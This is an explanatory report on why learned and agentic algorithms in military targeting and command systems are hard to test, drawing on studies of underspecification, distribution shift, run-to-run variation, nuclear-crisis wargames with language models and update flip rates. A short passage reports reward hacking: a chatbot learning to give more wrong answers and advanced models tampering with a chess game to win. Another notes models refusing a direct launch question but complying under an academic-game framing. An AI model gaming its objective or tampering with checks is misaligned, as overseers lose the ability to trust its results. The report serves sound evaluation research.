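# Algorithms in Military Systems: Why Their Behaviour Is Hard to Predict and How It Can Be Assured

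## What learned algorithms do in military systems, and how such systems used to be approved

An algorithm is a sequence of instructions that turns inputs into outputs. Armed forces have run algorithms inside weapons for half a century, and for most of that time engineers wrote the instructions by hand. *Algorithmic Warfare* (Layton, 2018), a paper for the Australian air force, gives the example of the Harpoon anti-ship missile of the 1970s. A Harpoon could fly for several minutes just above the sea, operate its own radar, pick one ship out of the radar picture and fly a complex attack against it, following logic its designers had written in advance. The same input produced the same output unless the hardware failed or the software had a fault.

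Armed forces are now adding learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that an engineer wrote. To build one that recognises warships, people label a large set of photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels. The finished model is also an algorithm. Layton's claim that learning machines do not give the same result every time holds for chatbots, which pick their words partly at random, and for systems that keep learning in service, but not for an image model whose numbers stay fixed. Such a model will in practice return the same label for the same picture, but an engineer has no written rule against which to check that label.

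Hand-written systems also fail. Horowitz recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that in 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko, which used no machine learning, falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. After a failure of that kind, engineers can look for the faulty rule and rewrite it, which they mostly cannot do with a learned component.

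### Four roles

The harm a wrong output can do depends on how the output is used, and is mildest when it goes to an analyst for review. In *Artificial Intelligence And War*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kuntz (2025) describes algorithms that scan millions of hours of video for objects resembling improvised explosive devices. Analysts review the candidates before anyone decides what they are. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, describes a similar division of labour in newer command systems, where machines sort data, flag anomalies and propose explanations, while soldiers interpret the result.

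A second role is recognising targets, where the algorithm labels an object as, for example, a tank, a launcher or a command post. The US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) does some of this work in its Maven Smart System. That system grew out of Project Maven, the 2017 programme to which Layton traces the term "algorithmic warfare". According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), Maven merges sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface where users identify targets and weigh responses.

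Algorithms also recommend plans. The US Air Force has a function called "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon for a target already identified. The 505th Command and Control Wing's *DAF Battle Network as lethal as ever, says C3BM leader* describes an event near Las Vegas held to design small AI services that would help operators choose.

Finally, an algorithm can act, through software tools or through a weapon. US Army Cyber Command is giving AI agents work on the Army's networks. Its commander said that a human remains in the loop for all of this work at present, and that his staff decide task by task what the agents may later do alone (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). In Ukraine, algorithms already act through weapons. Kuntz recounts how Ukrainian soldiers steered explosive-carrying drones by radio until Russian forces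 jammed the link. Ukraine responded in part with a drone that uses an image-recognition algorithm to identify the target and set off the charge at a specified distance. The US is setting up an organisation for such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a December memo about the command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

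A model's role depends on how people connect it to everything else, and the same model can fill several roles. Suppose a model labels one school bus in a thousand as a tank. An analyst with time to look again loses a minute to the mistake, but if the model feeds a weapon, the mistake may kill everyone on the bus. Kuntz accepts looser accuracy requirements for sorting because a person reviews the candidates without severe time pressure. A model can therefore become far more dangerous without any change to its code if someone connects its output to something new.

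### A vehicle recogniser inside a firing network

In Kuntz's example, engineers train a model on many labelled images of military tanks, military trucks and civilian school buses. In use, the model receives images of vehicles it has never seen and assigns each to one of those classes or to "other", which it needs because a battlefield will contain vehicles the engineers did not think to include.

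The labels then enter what Kuntz calls a sensor and firing network, which works in three stages:

1. Identification. The network finds possible enemy targets, checks them and describes them. A label alone is too little here. The later stages also need to know whether civilians are nearby, whether the target lies deep underground or behind heavy protection, how well the enemy defends it, and whether it is likely to drive away.
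2. Allocation. The network assigns the available weapons to the targets so as to get the most military effect while complying with the law of war, which among other things requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain.
3. Firing. Either a human operator decides to launch, or an algorithm launches under conditions that a human approved beforehand.

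Kuntz notes one further way in which firing can come about, which is carelessness: nobody exercised meaningful control either at the time or earlier.

She argues for building such a network because of its speed. If an invading force has only about 100 miles to cover, roughly the width of the Taiwan Strait, an algorithm may be the only way to match weapons to hundreds of moving vehicles in time. She found no sign in public sources that anyone has a network on that scale. The closest example is Israel's Iron Dome, which tracks incoming missiles and automatically launches interceptors at those heading for populated areas, with a reported success rate of 90 percent. That is good evidence that automatic firing can work over a limited area against a narrow class of objects, but weaker evidence that it would work against vehicles. An incoming missile can be identified by its path, while a truck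 carrying soldiers may move the same way as one carrying furniture.

An error in identification passes into both later stages. If a bus is identified as a tank, the allocation software may choose the best weapon for a tank, and the officer may correctly apply the firing rules for tanks, without either correcting the mistake.

### Agent Network

A current American programme resembles this, though the Defense Department describes it as making recommendations. The department launched Agent Network on June 25, 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific,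 Europe and Latin America, and the programme builds on the Palantir software that underlies Maven. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials told reporters the first uses would be in military decision-making and predictive targeting.

Agents of this sort make up an agentic system, in which a model pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and often keeps memory between tasks. Unlike the vehicle recogniser, which labels the images it is given, an agent decides which images to fetch.

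The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Its January 2026 release had described a wider scope for the project, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). The two statements are compatible if agents help with every step and a person makes each decision. Even then, the commander is choosing among whatever options the agents produced in seconds. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

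The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The announcement gives no criteria or pass mark and does not name a tester. A press release would not normally include these details, but without them outsiders cannot yet judge what the promise will mean in practice.

### The traditional route to approval

The terms "testing" and "operational evaluation" come from an older procedure, outlined below. Its details differ between countries and programmes, and its steps overlap in practice.

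1. The armed service writes down its requirements: what the system must do, how well, and in which conditions. For an anti-ship missile these would include the range, the roughest sea in which it must work and the share of shots that must hit.
2. In developmental testing, engineers and government testers measure the design against the requirements in laboratories and on ranges, often one function at a time. They expect to find faults, and the design keeps changing as they fix them.
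3. In operational testing, ordinary service members use the system in conditions as close to combat as a range allows, with other people playing the enemy. The testers now want to know whether a unit can carry out its mission with the thing, which a system can fail to allow even while meeting its specification.
4. The programme freezes the configuration. It records the exact hardware and software that went through the tests, usually before operational testing starts, because a result about a moving design would belong to no particular system. Anyone who wants a change later must get it approved, and someone must decide how much testing to repeat.
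5. A senior official decides whether to field the system.

Software with a learned component should be frozen as a version, which is one fixed combination of model, software, settings and connected tools. Changing any of them creates a new version.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three activities that people tend to conflate. Testing generates data about a system under stated conditions. Evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. In the determination to field, an authority, usually outside the test organisation, weighs that judgment together with operational need, cost and schedule. An official can therefore properly field a system that did badly in its tests if the need is pressing enough.

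The procedure is slow, and systems need other permissions too. One is an authority to operate, the security approval for running software on the department's systems. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that it can take up to 18 months, ExecutiveGov reported. The department is reviewing that process to speed it up. Such delays are tolerable for a missile that changes every few years. Horowitz also considers the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems one of the main obstacles to the American military adopting it.

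All five steps rely on inferring how the system will behave in service from how it behaved on the test range. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that this inference depends on eight assumptions: testers can bound what the system might do; they can specify its inputs; its connections to other systems are fixed; it behaves the same way when conditions repeat; old results still describe the system now in service (which they call evidence currency); its objective does not change; results about the parts apply to the whole; and an operator can supervise it.

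Testers can bound a system's behaviour without listing all of it by dividing the possible cases into groups and testing a sample from each. If a missile guides correctly at 20 kilometres and at 40, they infer that it also does so at 30, because the designers know of no rule that changes in between.

Richard and colleagues conclude that agentic systems weaken all eight assumptions. They relied on documents and expert interviews, not trials of fielded systems, and excluded ordinary machine learning, so their conclusion only partly applies to the vehicle recogniser. A frozen recogniser gives the same output for the same input, and it has no goal that could drift. It mainly undermines the assumptions about bounds and inputs. Nobody can list all the images that cameras over a battlefield will deliver, or predict which of them will flip the label from truck to tank. The assumption that evidence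 stays current also fails as soon as an engineer swaps the model or the enemy repaints its vehicles.

### Design uncertainty, operational complexity and the fog of war

Design uncertainty and operational complexity are different gaps in knowledge, though neither phrase is a term of military doctrine. Design uncertainty is what remains unknown about how a system will behave even when its code, training data and specification are available. Operational complexity is the number and interdependence of the conditions a system meets in use: terrain, weather, adversaries, other systems and human operators.

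Both differ from the uncertainty that soldiers have always faced. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, whom Kuntz quotes, wrote of "a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty". Commanders of his time, who fought with muskets and paper maps, did not know where the enemy was or what he would do next.

On a test range where the staff know the position of every vehicle, the weather and the camera angle, there is no fog of war and hardly any operational complexity. Design uncertainty remains, because engineers who can inspect every number in the vehicle recogniser's model still usually have to run it to learn what label it gives a new image. Operational complexity can make even a missile whose code its engineers fully understand hard to predict. They can work out its response to any one situation, but at sea, among fishing boats, decoys, storms and friendly ships, there are far too many situations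 to work through. Better reconnaissance reduces the fog over a particular battle, but it doesn't reduce design uncertainty or the variety of battles a system may have to fight in.

Kuntz uses two further terms, accuracy and robustness, for what a force needs to know before it relies on an algorithm. An algorithm is accurate if it is correct in a specific use, such as a recogniser picking out an enemy tank, and only an enemy tank, in a particular battle on a particular day. It is robust if it would still be correct in a similar future use that nobody can yet fully describe. Machine-learning researchers use the words more narrowly, with accuracy meaning the share of correct labels on a test set and robustness often meaning resistance to disturbed inputs. Kuntz's standard of accuracy covers the whole use, so a recogniser that labels every Russian tank correctly can still be inaccurate where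 both sides drive Russian tanks, because it may point weapons at friendly forces.

Soldiers in the field mostly need accuracy, but the official who approves fielding a system needs robustness, because the official must judge future uses from tests of past ones. In June 2025 Kuntz saw no indication that the Defense Department had department-wide metrics to support such decisions, although some individual programmes had excellent ones. She was working from the public record, and classified work may have gone further.

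## Why the behaviour of a learned component cannot be read off its design

An official who approves a conventional missile can use its design to predict its behaviour in conditions the tests did not cover, but mostly cannot do so with a learned component. The remaining design uncertainty has six sources that require different remedies, and some of it has no remedy.

### Examples in place of a requirement

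Developers train a recogniser on examples because nobody can write a rule that defines "enemy tank". The description "a tracked, armoured vehicle with a turret and a large gun" also fits self-propelled howitzers, friendly tanks and burnt-out wrecks, and an engineer would still have to express "turret" as a condition on pixels. Developers therefore use labelled photographs instead of a rule, but the photographs don't settle every case. If none of them shows a school bus full of soldiers, the model will still label such a bus, even though nobody has decided what the label should be.

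Labels also depend on the circumstances of the people who made them. Kuntz imagines a program that plans a search route through a village, using a recogniser that marks everyday objects with possible military uses as suspect or not suspect. Experienced soldiers labelled its training pictures. Their commanders had sent them first to the villages where guerrillas were most active, so they correctly marked a great many objects as suspect. When a tired, inexperienced patrol later uses the recogniser in a quiet village, it flags ordinary belongings. Together, the labels had changed the requirement to "suspect in the villages where guerrillas are most active", and nobody could object to the change because it was never written down.

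Language models get their requirements as text, which is also incomplete. A model's answers to a vague instruction may still agree with one another, so the user cannot rely on varied answers as a warning that something was missing. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes an experiment with programming tasks whose descriptions left something open. On 50.3 to 73.0 percent of such tasks from one set of short problems, depending on the set-up, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved identically. A staff officer who asks for "threats near the bridge" may likewise get the same reading of "near" every time, with no hint that another was possible.

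### Equal scores, different models

Machine-learning researchers also use "underspecification" for something narrower, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues defined and measured in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In this sense, a training process is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data that were not used in training.

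Their simplest case is an epidemic. Let I be the number of infected people, S the number still susceptible and N the whole population. Each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β and stays infectious for D days, so that

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D.

In the first weeks of an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average duration of infection. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.45 with a D of 4 days. Both pairs fit the early data, but with the first about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second about 12 percent. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting point. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

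To look for the same thing in image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard model, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. The researchers then tested all 50 on the ordinary test pictures, on corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

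| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The models' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and scores on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict which models would do best on pixelated ones. Models with equal scores also made different mistakes. Two models picked at random gave different labels to 16 percent of the ordinary pictures and 51 percent of the ObjectNet ones.

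The 50 models differ most on pixelated pictures, where all of them do badly. They get only about one in five right, which is too few for use in the field. But D'Amour and colleagues saw the effect in better models too. A larger model averaged 86.2 percent on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2 percent on pictures with changed contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. They also trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random start of the last training stage. The ten differed more from one another on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them had about equally trustworthy confidence scores on all four familiar types of camera, but the trustworthiness of their scores differed clearly on the fifth. An army that moves its vehicle recogniser to a new camera should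 expect the same problem.

The experiments date from 2020, and later work gives some reason to think that larger models behave more consistently across seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models' next-word probabilities. Larger models with different seeds became more similar again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones, so the result offers some reassurance about average text but less about the rare situations that worry an army. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs, nine seeds at each of five sizes, and found that some runs were outliers. Its largest model had 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

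Underspecification matters more when someone compares products than when an official approves a single frozen model, which testers can examine as closely as they like. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that in medical imaging, a claim that one model beats another needs a larger margin than the usual statistics suggest, because changing only the random seed used in training can shift a model's score. If a ministry compares two recognisers using one trained copy of each, the difference it finds may be due only to the seeds.

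### Winter photographs and a spring invasion

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. In Kuntz's example, an intelligence service wants to find where an invading army makes camp. The service is confident that the adversary will invade with the same units and equipment it takes on exercises, so engineers train a recogniser on photographs of those exercises. The exercises took place in winter, among leafless trees, with the vehicles in plain sight. The invasion comes in spring, with the trees in leaf and the vehicles well camouflaged.

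If the engineers had set aside a tenth of the exercise photographs for testing, the recogniser would have passed, because those pictures show the same bare trees and uncovered tanks. The result would have accurately measured its performance on winter exercises. Training 50 copies would not have revealed the problem either, since every copy would have learned from winter pictures and might well fail in the same way.

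The example is invented, but the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet shows how far performance can fall when the setting changes, and D'Amour and colleagues note that image models often fail on changes that people do not find difficult. Kuntz expects recognisers to be more reliable if they combine several kinds of sensor data, since something that looks like a Russian tank, has its metal content and gives off its heat probably is one. She adds that nobody has shown this systematically. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones in Ukraine now recognise targets at 1 kilometre on average in combat and at up to 2 in the best conditions, up from 300 metres, but that the models need continuous updates with fresh battlefield data as the enemy changes how it hides.

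### What looking inside can tell a tester

If engineers could read what the recogniser had learned from training, they might discover before spring that it relied on bare branches. They can inspect every one of its parameters, the numbers set by training, but these are hard to interpret. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts computer-vision models at up to hundreds of millions of parameters and language models at billions, and warns that the parameters generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem. For example, no single number in a vehicle recogniser represents "has a turret" in the way that one variable in a missile's guidance code holds the altitude.

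Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, can help testers find faults. Engineers can compute which parts of a picture most affected its label, and if the forest mattered more than the vehicle, they have found a fault. They can then confirm it by changing one thing at a time, such as showing the model the same tank with and without leaves around it. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Once testers suspect the ink, they can confirm its effect by comparing the model's output on pictures with and without it.

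However, a tester has to suspect a shortcut before these methods can confirm it. They explain results only for the pictures the tester tried, and cannot establish that the component uses no other shortcut on different pictures. The problem is worse with large language models. Richard and colleagues write that developers cannot interpret the internal mechanisms of frontier models and so rely mainly on watching what the models do with selected inputs. This is slightly overstated, because researchers can locate some internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, but they cannot yet use those patterns to guarantee how a model will handle the next input. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, since its explanation is another output and need not match whatever determined the answer.

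### The same question, a different answer

Unlike a frozen recogniser, which gives the same picture the same label every time, a language model usually gives different responses to the same prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely fragment, but in practice its choice still varies, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. When two fragments are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and it then continues from a different text.

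In an agentic system, a difference in the generated text may lead to a different action. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents in twelve combinations of model, supporting software and temperature, running each combination ten times on the same 500 software repair tasks. Depending on the combination, the best run solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the tasks than the worst. Results still varied at temperature zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

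One of those agents solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on an average try. Over five tries, it solved 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent every time. If its chance of success had been 34.4 percent on every task, it would have solved about half a percent of them all five times. So the agent solved some tasks reliably and others only occasionally, and a tester could not have told which were which from a single run.

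Everyday software shows a similar gap. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) asked an assistant that searches product documentation 739 questions, ten times each. It found the right page at least once for 69.4 percent of the questions and all ten times for 50.9 percent. When two answers to the same question differed in substance, the runs had most often diverged at the search stage. In a fifth of the differing pairs, the assistant had merely started a different number of searches at once. In 185 pairs, it followed the same steps both times but gave answers that flatly contradicted each other, so checking a log of its steps would not have revealed the problem.

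How much an agent's results vary between identical runs depends on the model it uses. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), three identical runs on database tasks had the same outcome for 78 to 79 percent of tasks with two models and for 93 percent with a third. That 93 percent includes the 28 percent of tasks that the third model failed all three times.

Richard and colleagues point out that testers can describe the variation in a single output statistically, but that this variation behaves differently along a chain of steps, where each output becomes the next input. For example, an agent that prepares target options might open three reports on a convoy in one run and four in another. If the fourth report identifies the convoy as a field hospital on the move, the two runs will end in opposite recommendations, and each will look well supported by the reports the agent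 read in that run.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several groups have measured this kind of inconsistency on questions of war. The largest of these studies is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts from these by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight language models. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to choose between no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

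A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent, with full agreement on 72 percent of prompts, and DeepSeek the least, with 25 percent. More than three quarters of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. A tester who asked only once could have recorded it as either willing or unwilling to threaten nuclear war in that situation, depending on the run. Almost all the nuclear answers, from every model, were threats, and nuclear use made up less than 2 percent.

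The researchers shuffled the order of the options on every run, so some of the disagreement between the five runs may come from the order. That effect must be small, because in the escalation scenarios the models chose each of the five positions between 17 and 23 percent of the time. The multiple-choice format is a more serious limit. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions. Consistent answers also don't show restraint, since Gemini chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

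Other experiments have found very different levels of aggression in language models. In the English-language scenarios of *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), the models chose to escalate once in more than 700 valid decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which language models ran eight simulated nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 possible actions. Every model was prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted three models against one another in 21 nuclear-crisis games with more than 300 turns. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, models under pressure sometimes scaled back their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

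All of these findings can be correct, because the experiments offered different choices in different stories, and a tendency measured in one did not carry over to the next. Smaller changes also affect the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in charge of a fictional country that could choose any level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch, and changed only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game, so a ministry that had tested with the direct question would have judged those models safe.

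### Scores that miss the purpose

Even a consistent system that engineers could read in full might pursue the wrong goal. On this point, Kuntz worries most about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training reinforces those that raise a score. The method suits chess, where the rules and the goal are exact, but war has no ready-made score, so engineers have to invent one. If they score a weapon-allocation program by vehicles destroyed per missile, it can score highly by hitting undefended supply trucks while the tanks keep advancing.

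She describes two cases in which something similar happened to language models. Developers often refine a chatbot by having people choose the better of two answers. In one study the reviewers disliked being told that the model did not know, so the model learned to answer more questions and gave more wrong answers in total. In the other study, models had to beat a very strong chess program, and the advanced ones often tampered with the game itself. More capable models did this more often, so better technology will not necessarily solve the problem.

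Testing can miss this fault completely if the testers use the same score as the people who trained the system, because a high result then only confirms that training worked. Kuntz recommends writing the goal so that the system must get direction from a person at regular points, or confining the system to a stated area and time.

### What more data would settle

More data would fix part of this problem, provided it was of the right kind. Spring pictures with camouflage nets would improve the winter recogniser, and labels from quiet villages would correct the search program. A million more winter photographs would not help, just as further early case counts in the epidemic will not separate β from D, however many are collected. A good measurement of how long patients stay infectious will separate them.

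More test runs reduce uncertainty about how often a model gives a particular answer. After a thousand runs of one prompt, a tester may know quite precisely that the model recommends a nuclear threat three times in ten, but still not know what it will recommend next time. Statisticians call uncertainty that knowledge can reduce epistemic, and uncertainty from chance in the process itself aleatory. Only a change of design reduces aleatory uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues suggest letting the question alone determine how many searches the agent starts, but they have not tested whether that works.

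Some problems remain however much data developers collect. They cannot collect images of an invasion before it happens. More data also cannot settle whether a school bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target, which is a decision for commanders and lawyers, or what the model should be scored on. Training a model on a hundred times as many images does not make it easier to interpret.

### Soldiers are unpredictable too

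Armies have always relied on people whose minds nobody can inspect. Soldiers mistake one vehicle for another, judge the same situation differently on different days, and sometimes follow an order so literally that they defeat its purpose. If commanders accept these faults in soldiers, it is fair to ask why they should demand more of an algorithm.

The objection has some force when applied to how often humans and algorithms go wrong. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, puts the strike accuracy of Ukraine's small piloted drones at 30 to 50 percent without AI and around 80 percent with it. These figures measure hits, not how often the drone or its pilot had picked the right target, and software that steers the last stretch of the flight may raise the number of hits without improving the choice of target. CSIS also points to the fatigue, stress and uneven skill of human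 operators, and reports that recognition software can identify some decoys and camouflage that deceive the eye. An algorithm may well make fewer mistakes than a tired soldier on a narrow recognition task in conditions like those of its training data. The evidence on advice in a crisis is thin, but it leans the other way. Jensen and colleagues cite a wargame between the United States and China in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. They have no human answers to their own scenarios, so it is unknown whether a group of generals would answer consistently on more than 43 percent of the prompts.

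Copies of a learned component are more likely than soldiers to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose that each of a hundred gunners, judging separately, mistakes a certain kind of bus for a tank one time in a hundred. When a column of such buses appears, about one gunner will get it wrong. A hundred drones with the same frozen recogniser, looking at the column from much the same angle, may make no mistakes or nearly a hundred. The average error rate over many columns could be the same for both groups, but only the drones could destroy the whole column. Kuntz writes that in systems combining several algorithms, small errors usually cancel when they vary independently and add up when they are all in the same direction. Soldiers' errors are not fully independent either, since soldiers share briefings, training and fear, but soldiers are not identical copies, as the drones' recognisers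 are.

A force could run several separately trained recognisers and treat disagreement between them as a warning. D'Amour and colleagues note that such groups of models are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The method is weaker when the recognisers' training data all have the same gap. For example, recognisers trained only on winter photographs may agree in spring and still be wrong.

People also show their uncertainty more clearly than a learned component does. A soldier who is unsure hesitates, asks a comrade or says that the light is bad, and other soldiers have a lifetime's practice in reading such signs. The recogniser outputs "tank" for a bus in the same form as it does for a tank. It may attach a confidence score, but the eye-disease models show that such a score can be reliable on familiar cameras and misleading on a new one. With agents, testers can check whether repeated runs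 agree. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), one of two measures of consistency predicted whether the agent had got the task right, and the other did not. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs, consistent behaviour mostly went with correct answers on easy tasks, but on hard tasks 52 of the 61 cases in which an agent behaved consistently were wrong.

People can also be confidently wrong, and none of these studies measures how often this happens to soldiers under fire. But armies have had centuries to learn how soldiers fail, and they use drill, ranks and second opinions to guard against those failures. They have had learned components for only a few years, and they often replace a model before anyone has learned how it fails.

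## How frequent updates make test results out of date

A test result describes the version of the system that was tested. Testers apply it to later use by assuming evidence currency, which Richard and colleagues describe as the assumption that a result stays valid until someone declares a change to the configuration. This worked for the Harpoon missile, whose guidance logic changed only when an engineer rewrote it. A system with a learned component can change in several other ways, and people do not declare all of these changes.

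### What can change

Configuration control means recording and approving changes after a programme freezes its configuration. The table shows how it would ordinarily handle changes to an agent that reads intelligence reports and prepares target options.

| What changes | Example | Would configuration control record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers set by training) | The supplier delivers a retrained model | Yes, if the force hosts the model. If the supplier runs it remotely, only if the supplier announces the change |
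| Training data | Developers add reports from a new theatre of war | Only as new weights, unless the developers also document the data |
| Prompts and settings | A staff officer rewords the agent's standing instructions | Only if the force counts prompts as part of the configuration |
| Connected tools | The owner of a database changes how its search function ranks results | It records a tool that someone adds or removes, but often misses a change inside one |
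| Accumulated memory | The agent stores its conclusions from last week | Normally not |
| Supplier | The contract moves to another company | Yes, as a new model |

Changes to the weights are easiest to miss when a supplier runs the model on its own servers. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) cites measurements from 2023 in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June, although the product's name stayed the same. A force can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of the weights on a closed network.

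An officer who rewords an agent's prompt may change its advice, even though the edit looks too minor to need approval and leaves the software unchanged. In one of the nuclear-crisis experiments, some models recommended a strike much less often when only the language of the prompt changed.

With connected tools, the change may come from outside the force. Richard and colleagues imagine a coalition in which a partner nation connects its own system to a shared network of agents, bringing its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation. The certified list of connections is then out of date, even if no other nation has changed anything.

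### Equal scores, different mistakes

Suppose that configuration control works perfectly and everyone knows that version 2 of the vehicle recogniser has replaced version 1. Each version labels 950 of the same 1,000 test pictures correctly. These scores are compatible with very different results on individual pictures:

| Mistakes in common | Both right | Only version 1 right | Only version 2 right | Both wrong |
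|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 950 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 25 | 925 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| None | 900 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A picture that only version 1, the old version, gets right is a negative flip, and one that only version 2 gets right is a positive flip. There can be anywhere from 0 to 100 flips in total. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips. This is zero in every row, so an official who sees only the two scores cannot tell which row applies.

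Negative flips matter in service because operators adapt to the version they have. If version 1 made most of its mistakes on trucks at dusk, its operators will have learned to check its output more carefully at dusk. Version 2 may be excellent at dusk but mislabel buses in the rain. Even if it makes no more mistakes overall, the operators will still be checking most carefully at dusk and may miss the new errors in the rain.

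In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues measured negative flips in image recognition as a share of all test pictures. They compared two copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting values. Both scored 78.3 percent, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the pictures. If half the differences went each way, about 5.2 percent of the pictures were negative flips. The two copies therefore shared roughly three quarters of their mistakes. The negative flip rate would have been about 17 percent if their mistakes had been independent. Even replacing AlexNet, an early and much weaker network, with this one produced 3 percent negative flips. Training the new model to imitate the old one where the old one was right reduced negative flips, but the only sure way to have none was to copy the old model.

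### Flip rates in language models

A language model's answers vary between runs, so a new mistake after an update may be due to chance. To account for this, Cacioli put 2,000 exam questions to each model ten times and counted only changes too large for ordinary variation to explain. For one pair of models, he compared these results with those from asking each question once. The single run missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the apparent changes it found were not reliable.

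Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, applied a stricter test to three successive OpenAI models. They asked 900 questions 50 times each and counted a question as better or worse only if the model's rate of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. The last two rows of the table are Cacioli's results for smaller open models, and the rest are Xu and Wu's.

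| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
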